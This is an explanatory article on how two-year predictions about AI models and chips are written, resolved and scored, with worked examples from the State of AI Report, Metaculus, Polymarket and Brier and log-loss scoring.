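# Two-year predictions about AI and semiconductors: how they are scored and how often they come true

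## What counts as a two-year prediction about AI or chips

Every year investors, market analysts, company executives and panels of experts publish one- to three-year predictions about AI models, the chips that run them and the markets for both. Anyone can later check a prediction that names an event or a quantity and has a deadline. The horizon is the time between the prediction and its deadline, and the resolution is the decision, after the deadline, on whether the prediction came true. "Two-year" is a loose label, since many of the best-kept records are of predictions with horizons of only twelve months. The person who made a prediction is usually the one who grades it.

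### A forecast that missed its deadline

In October 2023 the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field by the investor Nathan Benaich and his firm Air Street Capital, forecast that some group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single large model. Training is the computing work that produces a model, and at this scale it occupies tens of thousands of chips for months. Air Street Press, the firm's own outlet, said the edition's ten predictions covered "the next 12 months", and TIME (2023) listed this one in nearly identical words, so there is little doubt about what it claimed. The next edition, *State of AI Report 2024* (Benaich, 2024), came out on October 10, 2024. The forecast was scored as a miss, and the scorecard in *AI predictions for 2027* still carries the comment "Not quite yet — let's give it another year." The report's later review of its errors lists the forecast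 among those that were early, "then overtaken by events".

In 2018 the report also predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean semiconductor companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The report graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The prediction would probably have counted as a hit if its deadline had been four years.

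Anyone who extended the existing trend in training costs would have bet against a $1 billion run within the forecast's twelve-month deadline. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had put the cost of training GPT-4, released in March 2023, at "more than" $100 million, according to Fortune (2024). Going from $100 million to $1 billion by October 2024 required a tenfold rise in nineteen months, or growth of a little over four times a year. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of 45 leading models and found growth of 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. They wrote that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if that trend held. Their paper appeared after the forecast, but most of the trend was already visible.

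It is harder to tell whether events have overtaken the forecast than the report's phrase implies. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run on the chart is still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, though the data cover only some models. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch gives ranges instead of a total, with 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives about $130 million and multiplying the high ends gives about $1.2 billion, though it would be surprising if all three inputs were at the high end.

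Epoch thinks this run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September, inside the forecast's twelve months, but OpenAI released the model only in early 2025. So when the State of AI Report graded its forecast in October 2024, the run most likely to prove it right may already have finished without outsiders knowing. Tom's Hardware's *AI models that cost $1 billion to train are underway* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying in summer 2024 that some models then in training were "more like a billion".

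The answer also depends on what "train a single model" includes. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind its released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If a share of that spending counts toward the cost of one model, the total could reach $1 billion much sooner, and somebody has probably spent that much since 2024. Scoring the prediction for 2024 as a miss looks right if only the final run counts, and public estimates do not yet clearly show that anyone has spent $1 billion on one since. Estimates for the final run also depend on the method. Cottier and colleagues got figures about twice as high when they priced the chips at cloud rental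 rates instead of spreading the purchase cost over the chips' working life.

### The forms a prediction takes

Predictions about AI and chips need to be sorted by type so that each can be checked with a suitable method. Weather services, which have checked their forecasts for well over a century, already do this. The verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, treats a maximum temperature as a number on a continuous scale and a tropical cyclone as an object with a path and an intensity.

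The $1 billion forecast is a yes/no event, the most common form. Many such forecasts have a threshold. In 2021, the State of AI Report forecast that the market value of ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print patterns on advanced chips, would reach $500 billion within a year. On October 3, 2022, it was about $165 billion. Others are that something will not happen. In 2020, the report predicted that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, would not complete its purchase of the processor designer Arm. A year later, it graded the prediction correct because the deal was still under investigation at the deadline. A yes/no event is easy to grade when the wording is precise, but the grade doesn't show how close the forecast came. The ASML forecast would also have been a miss if the company had reached $495 billion. Readers also can't tell whether the forecaster was nearly certain or thought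 the odds were slightly better than even.

A point forecast is a single number, which a grader can score by its distance from the outcome. Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training by the start of 2027, the first having been xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. If the count turns out to be 27, the forecast was off by three, which most people would call good. But the number alone does not show how wide a range the forecaster had in mind, and the best number to give depends on how errors are scored. For example, if an analyst thinks that sales of a chip have a 60% chance of being $100 billion and a 40% chance of being $200 billion, the best answer is the median, $100 billion, when the grader counts the plain size of the error, but the mean, $140 billion, when the grader squares it. *Making and Evaluating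 Point Forecasts (2009)* therefore argues that forecasters must know in advance either the error measure or the quantity they should report. Published market forecasts seldom state either.

A forecast stated as a probability records how confident the forecaster is, but one outcome is almost no evidence of whether that probability was right. If Benaich had given the $1 billion run a 30% chance, neither the actual miss nor a hit would have shown him wrong. A grader needs many of his forecasts to check whether the events he rates at 30% happen about 30% of the time.

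Some predictions are about who will be ahead, and whether they come true can depend on which ranking is used. The State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the leading American ones on a major leaderboard. It claimed a hit when the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place on a web development leaderboard, while conceding that this was not overall supremacy. The result also depends on whether the prediction uses a fixed or moving target. Another of the report's hits was its 2024 forecast that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1, which is a fixed target. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, predicted for 2024 that the best closed models would stay well ahead of the best open ones, and the author of that prediction marked it right too. Both forecasts can be right because an open model can surpass o1 while the best closed models continue to improve.

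A stock pick is also, in effect, a ranking, because the person making it predicts that one share will do better than the alternatives. In a year when all chip shares rise, a pick's gain proves little until someone compares it with an index of chip shares over the same dates. Even then, the grade covers only the price, not whether the reasons for the pick were sound.

Scenarios are the hardest form to grade. A scenario tells a connected story, often month by month, in which one development leads to the next. A grader can judge the dated claims one by one, but someone has to choose which sentences count as claims, and the links between them usually go ungraded. A whole scenario is also much less likely to come true than any one of its parts. Ten independent claims with an 80% chance each have about an 11% chance of all coming true. Very short forecasts can be hard to grade too. One of the State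 of AI Report's open forecasts for 2027 reads, in full, "AGI 2027." AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people across most mental work, and people disagree widely about what would qualify. The forecast has no resolution criteria, meaning rules written in advance for what would settle it, so whoever grades it will have to decide what it meant.

### Who makes predictions, and what they gain

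Writers who publish annual lists of predictions, such as Benaich, gain readers on the day of publication but are graded a year later, when fewer people are looking. This favours striking predictions over safe ones. Several of these writers are also investors, who benefit commercially from a reputation for foresight. But a writer who publicly grades a list every year does more than most commentators, and the State of AI Report's record of 33 full hits out of 69 predictions suggests that its misses are not being hidden.

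Market analysts sell forecasts of chip sales and spending to clients who need them for budgeting. An analyst whose forecast is close to the others is rarely the only one embarrassed if it proves wrong, which probably makes published forecasts more alike.

Executives have information that outsiders lack, but they also have something to sell. In August 2023 Amodei suggested that models costing over $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that "by 2025 we may have a $10 billion model", Fortune reports. By mid-2024 his forecast had become "ten or a hundred billion" in "2025, 2026, maybe 2027", according to Tom's Hardware. That range covers a factor of ten in cost and three years, so it would be hard to prove wrong before the end of 2027. In early 2025 his company told Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor who writes about AI, that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars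 and that much bigger models were coming. Mollick added this to his article on the model, and the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted it. A chipmaker's roadmap is also a prediction by executives, but customers plan around it and the company can work to make it come true.

Expert panels and crowds have less incentive to make bold predictions to attract an audience. Panel members answer a survey, often without their names attached to particular answers, so a bold answer doesn't get them attention. Forecasting platforms, which are websites where anyone can enter a probability, usually reward forecasters by ranking them on accuracy. This encourages accurate answers to the questions asked but gives people little reason to ask awkward new ones.

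### Why one to three years, and how chips reach a data centre

AI companies replace their leading models within about a year, and chip designers release a new generation of AI accelerators (chips built or used mainly to train and run AI models) every year or two. A prediction that looks one to three years ahead therefore covers one or two generations of each. Models and chips can change significantly in that time, and the prediction can still be graded soon enough for people to learn from the result while the question matters.

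A new accelerator typically takes two years or more from first design work to shipment, and a new factory takes several years to reach full production. So much of what the chip industry can ship two years from now is already visible in construction sites, equipment orders and announced designs.

Companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Google design accelerators but do not manufacture them. A foundry, most often TSMC in Taiwan, makes the chip on a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology sold under a name such as 3nm. Other companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that supply the accelerator with data. A packaging plant then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a common base. The finished part goes into a server for a data-centre buyer, which is either a cloud company or an AI company that rents the capacity. A shortage at any step holds up the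 rest, so a forecast of "chip supply" can be right about foundry output but wrong about the number of working accelerators.

Buyers at the end of this chain also make forecasts, and they stake money on them. Anthropic uses chips from four suppliers (Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD) and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Its five largest compute contracts would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once delivered, while its revenue was running at about $46 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, so the contracts amount to a prediction about demand. Forecasters can use such commitments to estimate supply two years ahead, but the demand needed to pay for them is much harder to estimate.

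### Being right often and being informative

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three qualities that people conflate when they call a weather forecast good: it matches what the forecaster believes, it matches what happened, and it helps someone make a better decision. A hit rate, the share of graded predictions that came true, measures only the second quality, and not very well.

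Most specific events do not happen in any given year, so it is easy to be right by predicting that they won't. Meteorologists faced this problem as early as 1884, when, as Murphy recounts elsewhere, a Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results from an experimental programme of tornado forecasts. Tornadoes are so rare at any one place and time that someone who always forecast "no tornado" would almost always be right but would warn nobody. The State of AI Report makes the same point about AI: "Predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say nothing."

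Suppose that of a hundred possible events, such as mergers, bans or broken records, five will happen within the year, a base rate of 5%. Someone who predicts that none of them will happen is right 95 times. Someone who predicts that six will happen, and is right about three, has a hit rate of only 50% but has told readers far more, because the events they named happened at ten times the base rate. Real lists mix safe predictions that something won't happen with riskier predictions that something will. One of the State of AI Report's correct predictions, from 2019, was that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles that year. The highest figure it found was Waymo's 1.45 million. The report picks its own best predictions by consequence and difficulty, and it chose as most consequential its 2020 forecast that attention-based networks, the design behind today's language models,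 would take over computer vision.

Murphy's third kind of goodness depends on when a forecast is made as well as on what it predicts. A company that must order accelerators 12 to 18 months ahead gains little from a correct forecast of a shortage that is six months away, but a rougher forecast made two years ahead might have changed its order.

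## Recording a prediction and deciding whether it came true

### Turning a vague claim into a gradable one

Suppose someone predicted in March 2025 that "agents will be much better by 2025". Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. By December, most people would probably have agreed that agents had improved, but nobody could have named a result that would have proved the prediction wrong.

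*Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, recommends a test devised by the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a genuine clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. One of the platform's examples of a question that is hard to settle this way is whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators", because nobody has settled how to tell such a goal from one they did supply. A prediction that something will be "much better" has the same problem.

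The first step in making a prediction like "agents will get better" scorable is to replace "agents" and "better" with something that somebody measures. One such measure is the time horizon that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes for each leading model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do it, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

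The claim then needs a threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a little over 160 minutes by the end of the year, so a forecaster could meet a threshold of 100 minutes just by assuming the trend would continue. A threshold of 300 minutes is nearly twice the trend and seems a fair reading of "much better".

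"By 2025" also needs an exact date, since a reader could take it to mean the start or the end of the year. Even "December 31" is ambiguous without a time zone. Metaculus uses Coordinated Universal Time unless a question names another zone, while Good Judgment Open uses Pacific Time. If a Californian company released a model at 8 p.m. local time on December 31, it would meet the deadline on Good Judgment Open but miss it by four hours on Metaculus.

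METR measures models after their release, so the forecaster has to name a second date, on which someone will look up the result, and a fallback in case there is nothing to look up. With a probability attached, the prediction might become:

> At least one AI model released to the public by 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2025 will have a 50% time horizon of at least 300 minutes in METR's table as it stands on February 1, 2026. If METR has no such table online that day, the prediction is void. The forecast probability is 30%.

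The forecaster has to store a dated copy of the prediction that they cannot edit. A post on their own blog isn't enough, because they could change it later without anyone noticing. They can save the page to a public web archive or enter the forecast on a forecasting platform. Good Judgment Open doesn't let users delete forecasts because, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, people would otherwise withdraw when they expected a bad score. Someone who wants to keep a prediction private until the deadline can publish a cryptographic hash of it, which is a short code computed from the text. If anyone changes a word, the text will no longer match the code.

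This prediction is quick to check. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, so the prediction came true.

The new claim is much narrower than the old one, however, because a horizon on METR's tasks does not show whether agents have become better at booking travel or running an office. GJ Open deliberately words some questions loosely because, it argues, important events can happen in many ways, and criteria that name only one or two of them may miss what occurs. Metaculus prefers precise criteria and suggests covering a broad theme with several narrow questions. Metaculus's approach seems better for a published list of predictions, since readers can see which parts of the theme the author got right.

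### What goes wrong at the deadline

Ordinary words can make even a carefully worded prediction ambiguous. *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for less than $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as regular sales, and an arbiter had to settle the matter.

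The sums at stake can be much larger. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a dispute on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on future events. Traders had bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He then went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. The final ruling was "No", and many traders were furious.

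Disputes like this are rare. Mahrous (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found that traders formally challenged the outcome of 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket contracts (0.31%). The odds of a challenge were about five times as high for contracts with no identifiable data source as for those settled by a mechanical data feed. The odds also rose 23% with each additional school grade of reading difficulty in the rules. Contracts with a clause about unusual cases, such as a postponement, were more likely to be disputed than contracts with none, but among contracts with such clauses, those covering more cases were less likely to be disputed. Mahrous's explanation is that contract writers add these clauses when they expect trouble.

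These are associations, so they do not prove that clearer drafting prevents disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket events, half of them disputed, and asked which would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues concluded that disputes come mainly from how events unfold. Both results can be true, because wording may raise the risk of disputes across thousands of contracts but be little help in predicting whether any one contract will be disputed. Even among the 5% of contracts that Mahrous's model rated riskiest, traders challenged fewer than one in fifty.

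A clearly worded prediction can still be hard to grade if the outcome falls just short, as it would have if the best model had reached 295 minutes. The State of AI Report grades such predictions as "partial", a third verdict that earns half credit in one of its two accuracy figures. It gives a partial when the predicted event happened at a different size, when the predicted trend came from a different actor, or when something approached a threshold without crossing it. The report advises readers to be suspicious of these verdicts. "Approached" has no lower limit, so a grader can stretch it after the fact. A forecaster can prevent this by stating in the prediction which range counts as partial, for example 240 to 299 minutes.

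A prediction that names the wrong company is harder to score. The report's clearest example of getting the trend right but the company wrong is a forecast about Apple and AI that runs on personal devices. The report's definition of a partial seems to cover that forecast, yet the report discusses it among the misses, so it isn't clear when a prediction with the wrong name gets half credit and when it gets none. The score should probably depend on what the prediction was for. Someone deciding whether to buy Apple shares needed the name to be right, while a maker of phone chips may have cared only about the trend.

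GJ Open does not count events that happen after a stated deadline. The State of AI Report applies the same rule, on the grounds that a forecast must be able to fail by its deadline. It is harder to score an event that happens on time but becomes public only afterwards, as may have happened with the $1 billion training run. GJ Open uses the date the event occurred, regardless of when the press reports it. Metaculus may change a verdict that was wrong given the information available at the time, but this might not cover a cost that no outsider knew. A forecaster can avoid the problem by specifying whether the event itself or a credible media report of it must come by the deadline.

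### Questions that nobody can settle

Some predictions can't fairly be resolved as yes or no, and Metaculus has used two labels for them since April 2023. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance because reports conflict or an expected source has stopped publishing. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them or an assumption behind the question no longer holds. A question about whether a training run cost more than $1 billion would be Ambiguous if the company never disclosed the cost and outside estimates fell on both sides of that figure. Metaculus would probably annul a question about the price of a company's next flagship chip if the company began selling only complete servers. Neither kind of question affects anyone's score.

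Such questions are left unscored to be fair to forecasters. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read them carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own. Metaculus also warns against questions that could resolve Yes but have no clear way to resolve No. One example is "Some laboratory has secretly trained a model on stolen chips", which no amount of searching could disprove. If the platform annulled the question whenever no proof appeared, every forecaster would do best by answering close to 100%.

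Annulment is fairly common even when questions are carefully written. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, according to Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. An author who grades their own list could annul embarrassing predictions, so the number of annulled predictions should be reported with the hit rate.

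### When the measure changes under a forecast

The verdict on a prediction can depend on the day someone checks it, even if the prediction is clear, on time and well sourced. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, published by METR in March 2026, included a fix that lowered METR's time horizon values for recent models by up to 20%. Any cut of more than about 6% would take Claude Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to below 300, even though the model itself had not changed. The prediction about agents keeps its verdict because it was tied to the February 1 table. If its wording had been only "according to METR", a grader in February and a grader in April could have disagreed without either making a mistake.

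Benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, can change more drastically. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of extremely hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June update addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the set. According to systems-analysis.ru, a secondary source, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

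A prediction that a model would solve 45 problems in that tier could no longer come true. A prediction of 90% still made sense, but it now applied to a different test. When the official answer to a problem is wrong, a model that finds the right answer gets no credit, so correcting the set can raise scores without any model improving. Scores did rise, while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, an aggregator's summary of Epoch's posts. Forecasts of a particular score were therefore probably affected more than forecasts about which model would lead.

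Forecasts of chip sales are also harder to score because organizations publish different totals. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), the industry body whose figures are used to settle most chip-market forecasts, put worldwide sales in 2025 at $792 billion. The research firm Gartner first counted $793 billion but had raised its figure to $809 billion by August 2026 (Gartner, 2026). A forecast that sales would reach $800 billion in 2025 came true only by Gartner's later count.

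Growth forecasts also depend on which estimate of the previous year's sales is used. Gartner expects semiconductor sales of $1,555 billion in 2026, which would be 92% above its later estimate for 2025 but 96% above its first.

Unless a question says otherwise, GJ Open resolves it using the first release of a statistic and ignores later revisions. This gives forecasters a quick and final answer, but sometimes they are graded against a number that the publisher has since revised. When a source is defunct or inadequate, Metaculus administrators by default try to replace it with a functional equivalent. WSTS and Gartner figures differ slightly, which usually would not matter when replacing one with the other, but does for a threshold of $800 billion.

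### Who gives the verdict

Authors usually grade their own predictions. They know what they meant, but they also benefit from a generous verdict and may remember a prediction as closer to the outcome than it was. The State of AI Report tries to offset this by leaving the original wording unchanged and publishing a one-line justification with each verdict. This gives readers something specific to dispute, though the verdicts are still not neutral.

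An outside grader has less to gain than the forecaster from marking a prediction correct, but has to guess what the forecaster meant. The grading can also be informal. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades a scenario from 2021. The grader spent roughly an hour on three years' worth of predictions, relied mostly on intuition with an occasional web search, and changed several scores after another forecaster had seen them. One prediction was "the hype is building", and an outsider who turns such a line into a claim about a particular year is also writing part of the scoring criteria.

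Forecasting platforms have their staff decide whether a prediction came true. Only administrators, not question writers, can resolve a Metaculus question, and the Metaculus competition rules leave final resolutions to the company's "sole discretion". Metaculus normally rejects any question that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, which keeps the system workable but favours events that are easy to look up. GJ Open may consult outside experts when an outcome is controversial, but it also makes the final decision itself.

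For questions it considers especially important, Metaculus can name a Resolution Council of one or more people in the criteria, so forecasters know in advance whose judgement they are predicting. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome and puts up a bond, and the outcome becomes final unless another person challenges it in time. A challenge can lead to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA. Wen and colleagues point out that a small group could decide the result if voting power is concentrated or few holders take part.

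Two graders would be enough for an annual list of ten predictions, and a council would be excessive. The author could publish a verdict and a reason for each prediction, and an outsider could grade the same list before seeing the author's verdicts. Their disagreements would show readers which predictions were badly worded.

### Language models as graders

Language models could greatly reduce the work of grading, and they can also help before resolution by extracting predictions from long texts. The 2025 evaluation of the scenario compared its author's own list of 33 predictions with one produced by o3-mini, an OpenAI model. The model listed 29, and the author judged 23 of them valid, including two that he had missed. But it also merged separate predictions, skipped whole passages and invented deadlines, for example by turning a passage about China in 2024 into a prediction for 2030. An invented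 deadline is a serious error because it can change the verdict, and the final score would not show that this had happened.

The same model was poor at resolving predictions. Its correctness scores differed from the author's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The author used web search for some predictions but the model had no access to it, so this is weak evidence about what a model with web search could do.

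Bosse and colleagues, who work at the forecasting company FutureSearch, tested a stronger system. Three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and resolved each of 1,499 questions, and an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 decided the answer when they disagreed. An expert forecaster then carefully checked a random sample of 100 and found four errors. At that rate, a writer who makes ten predictions a year would get about one wrong verdict every two or three years, which is probably fewer than many writers make when they grade their own predictions.

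However, the questions in that test were unusually easy to resolve. The company had kept only those that its own checks rated as certain to be resolvable, and all of them had deadlines within about three months. Even so, the system was poor at recognising broken questions, and identified only one of the three, out of 100, that the expert thought should be annulled. It also had trouble confirming that obscure events had not happened, since an agent may find no report of an event because it searched badly. Checking a question by hand took 13 minutes on average even with AI assistance, so the temptation to skip the check is strong.

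Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, got lower accuracy with smaller models. Three of them read the same search results for 1,189 questions from Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on events. A vote weighted by the models' confidence matched Kalshi's own verdict 83.4% of the time, while answering "No" to every question would have scored 59%. Accuracy fell to about 76% when the models read and answered each other's arguments, apparently because some abandoned correct answers after reading confident but wrong arguments. The vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies. There were only 50 company questions, but many predictions about AI and chips are of that kind.

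Kota found that all three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and that they were right on 97.9% of those. A grader could accept those verdicts and spend the time saved on the rest. Some shared mistakes would still get through, because the models often failed on the same questions.

Disputed questions are a harder test, and the right answer is less clear. In 259 disputed Polymarket cases, the best model that Wen and colleagues tried agreed with the final ruling 89.6% of the time. This figure measures agreement with the token holders, who may have been wrong on a question like the one about the suit.

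### Fixing the verdict's terms in advance

When a prediction remains doubtful, whoever grades it can publish, with the verdict, the evidence that would change it. The State of AI Report could have marked its $1 billion forecast a miss in October 2024 and said it would change the verdict if the developer or Epoch AI later put the cost of a final training run completed within the forecast's twelve months at $1 billion or more. Readers could then check a later estimate for GPT-4.5 against that condition instead of arguing about whether events had "overtaken" the forecast. The condition has to keep the original deadline, or late events could be counted as hits.

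The other safeguard is to decide how generously to read unclear wording before looking at the outcomes. A grader who decides only afterwards whether the $1 billion forecast meant the final run alone is in effect choosing the verdict. A reasonable standard is what a careful reader would have understood the sentence to mean on the day it appeared. If two meanings were equally natural, the grader can choose the one the author evidently intended, but that intention should not override clear wording. The grader should apply the same standard to the whole list, because reading only the near misses generously will raise almost any hit rate.

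It is better to settle what a prediction means while it is still open. Metaculus is most willing to clarify a question that opened recently, because forecasters can still adjust their forecasts with little harm to their scores. The author of a published list can likewise answer readers' questions in a dated note during the first few weeks, without changing the original wording.

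## Turning verdicts into a score

Once every prediction has a verdict, the simplest summary is the hit rate. Suppose a grader marks five of ten predictions true, two partly true and three false. The hit rate is 50% if only the true predictions count, 60% if the partly true ones get half credit, and about 63% (five out of eight) if the partly true ones are left out. All three are defensible, so a published hit rate needs a note on how its author treated partial verdicts.

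The date of grading also affects the score. A prediction that something will happen by the end of 2027 can come true in 2026 but can't fail until 2027 is over, so a grader who counts only settled predictions will include early successes and miss later failures. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this problem in tests of AI forecasting. In one set of questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early, so a model that knew it was answering settled questions could work out those answers without forecasting.

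Safe predictions inflate a hit rate, as the "no tornado" forecasts showed, and forecasters choose which predictions to list. If someone with five hits out of ten adds ten near-certain predictions, such as "Nvidia will announce a new product next year", and all ten come true, their hit rate rises to 75%.

Probabilities help, but not if the grader turns them back into hits and misses. Take an invented forecaster who made five one-year predictions:

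| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chip designer ships its next accelerator | 90% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Cloud companies spend more than last year | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| A Chinese model leads a named leaderboard | 70% | No | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| HBM prices rise | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| A regulator blocks a named merger | 30% | No | 0.09 | 0.36 |
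| Average | | | 0.158 | 0.48 |

If any probability above 50% counts as a "yes", the forecaster was right four times out of five, or 80%. Someone who said 51% to the first four and 49% to the last would also get 80%, as would someone who said 99% and 1%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that when a score uses a cut-off, two forecasts on the same side of it are scored the same. Paleka and colleagues would use this kind of hit rate as a sanity check but never as the main measure.

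### Two scores for probabilities

The last two columns of the table belong to scores that do use the whole probability. Glenn Brier proposed the first of them in 1950 for weather forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible score is 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The invented forecaster scores 0.158.

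The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log loss = average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

The forecaster gave the Chinese model a 70% chance of leading, and so a 30% chance of not leading. It did not lead, so the score for that prediction is −ln 0.3, or 1.20. The average over the five predictions is about 0.48, compared with 0.69 for someone who always says 50%. Some publishers leave out the minus sign, in which case higher is better.

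These formulas are more complicated than simply awarding forecasters the probability they gave to the right answer, because that simpler rule rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the question of whether a fair die will show a six. Under the simpler rule, a forecaster who gives the true chance, about 17%, earns 0.72 on average, while one who says 5% earns 0.80.

The Brier score removes this temptation. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the penalty they should expect is:

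q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The log score's expected penalty, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), also has its only minimum at p = q. On the die question, the log score gives the honest forecaster −0.45 on average and the one who says 5% −0.54. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper when the forecaster's true belief is the single best report. The hit rate is not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 60% does just as well by saying 99%.

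Where the two scores differ is in how they treat confident mistakes. Here are the three forecasters who all got 80% right, along with one who said 60% to everything:

| Forecaster | Hit rate | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five probabilities | 80% | 0.158 | 0.48 |
| 51% or 49%, on the same sides | 80% | 0.244 | 0.68 |
| 99% or 1%, on the same sides | 80% | 0.196 | 0.93 |
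| 60% every time | 60% | 0.240 | 0.67 |

The forecaster who said 99% comes second by the Brier score. A single confident mistake puts them last by log loss, behind someone who gave every event the same probability. The squared gap can't exceed 1, but log loss has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 100% to something that doesn't happen gets an infinite penalty. Metaculus points out that moving from 99% to 99.9% improves a forecaster's score by 0.009 if they are right and worsens it by 2.3 if they are wrong. The site accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

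Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that strictly proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even after infinitely many forecasts, so a grader has to choose the score that suits the purpose. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends that graders always include the log score, partly because it can be interpreted directly in terms of probabilities and information. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. Metaculus uses log scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences. For example, someone who depends on chips from Taiwan needs to know whether the chance of a blockade is 1% or 0.01%. If no blockade comes, the Brier score hardly separates those two forecasts. If one does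 come, the log loss is 4.6 for the 1% forecast and 9.2 for the 0.01% forecast.

The log score is very sensitive to wrong verdicts. If 4% of verdicts were wrong at random, about the error rate of FutureSearch's automated grader, a forecaster who was certain of an event would minimize their expected log loss by saying 96%. Saying 99.9% instead would raise it from 0.17 to 0.28. Paleka and colleagues make this argument about forecasting datasets in general. An annual list of AI predictions usually has a few debatable verdicts, so the Brier score is probably the safer main measure, though it's easy to publish both.

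One complaint about the Brier score is that a value like 0.158 is hard to interpret. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, converts the score into a "Brier Index", which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Perfect foresight gives 100%, and always answering 50% gives 50%. The invented forecaster gets about 60%, the same as someone who always said 60% about events that happened and 40% about events that didn't. The index is different from the share of predictions that came true. A forecaster who said 51% before every event that happened and 49% before every event that didn't would have a perfect hit rate but an index of 51%.

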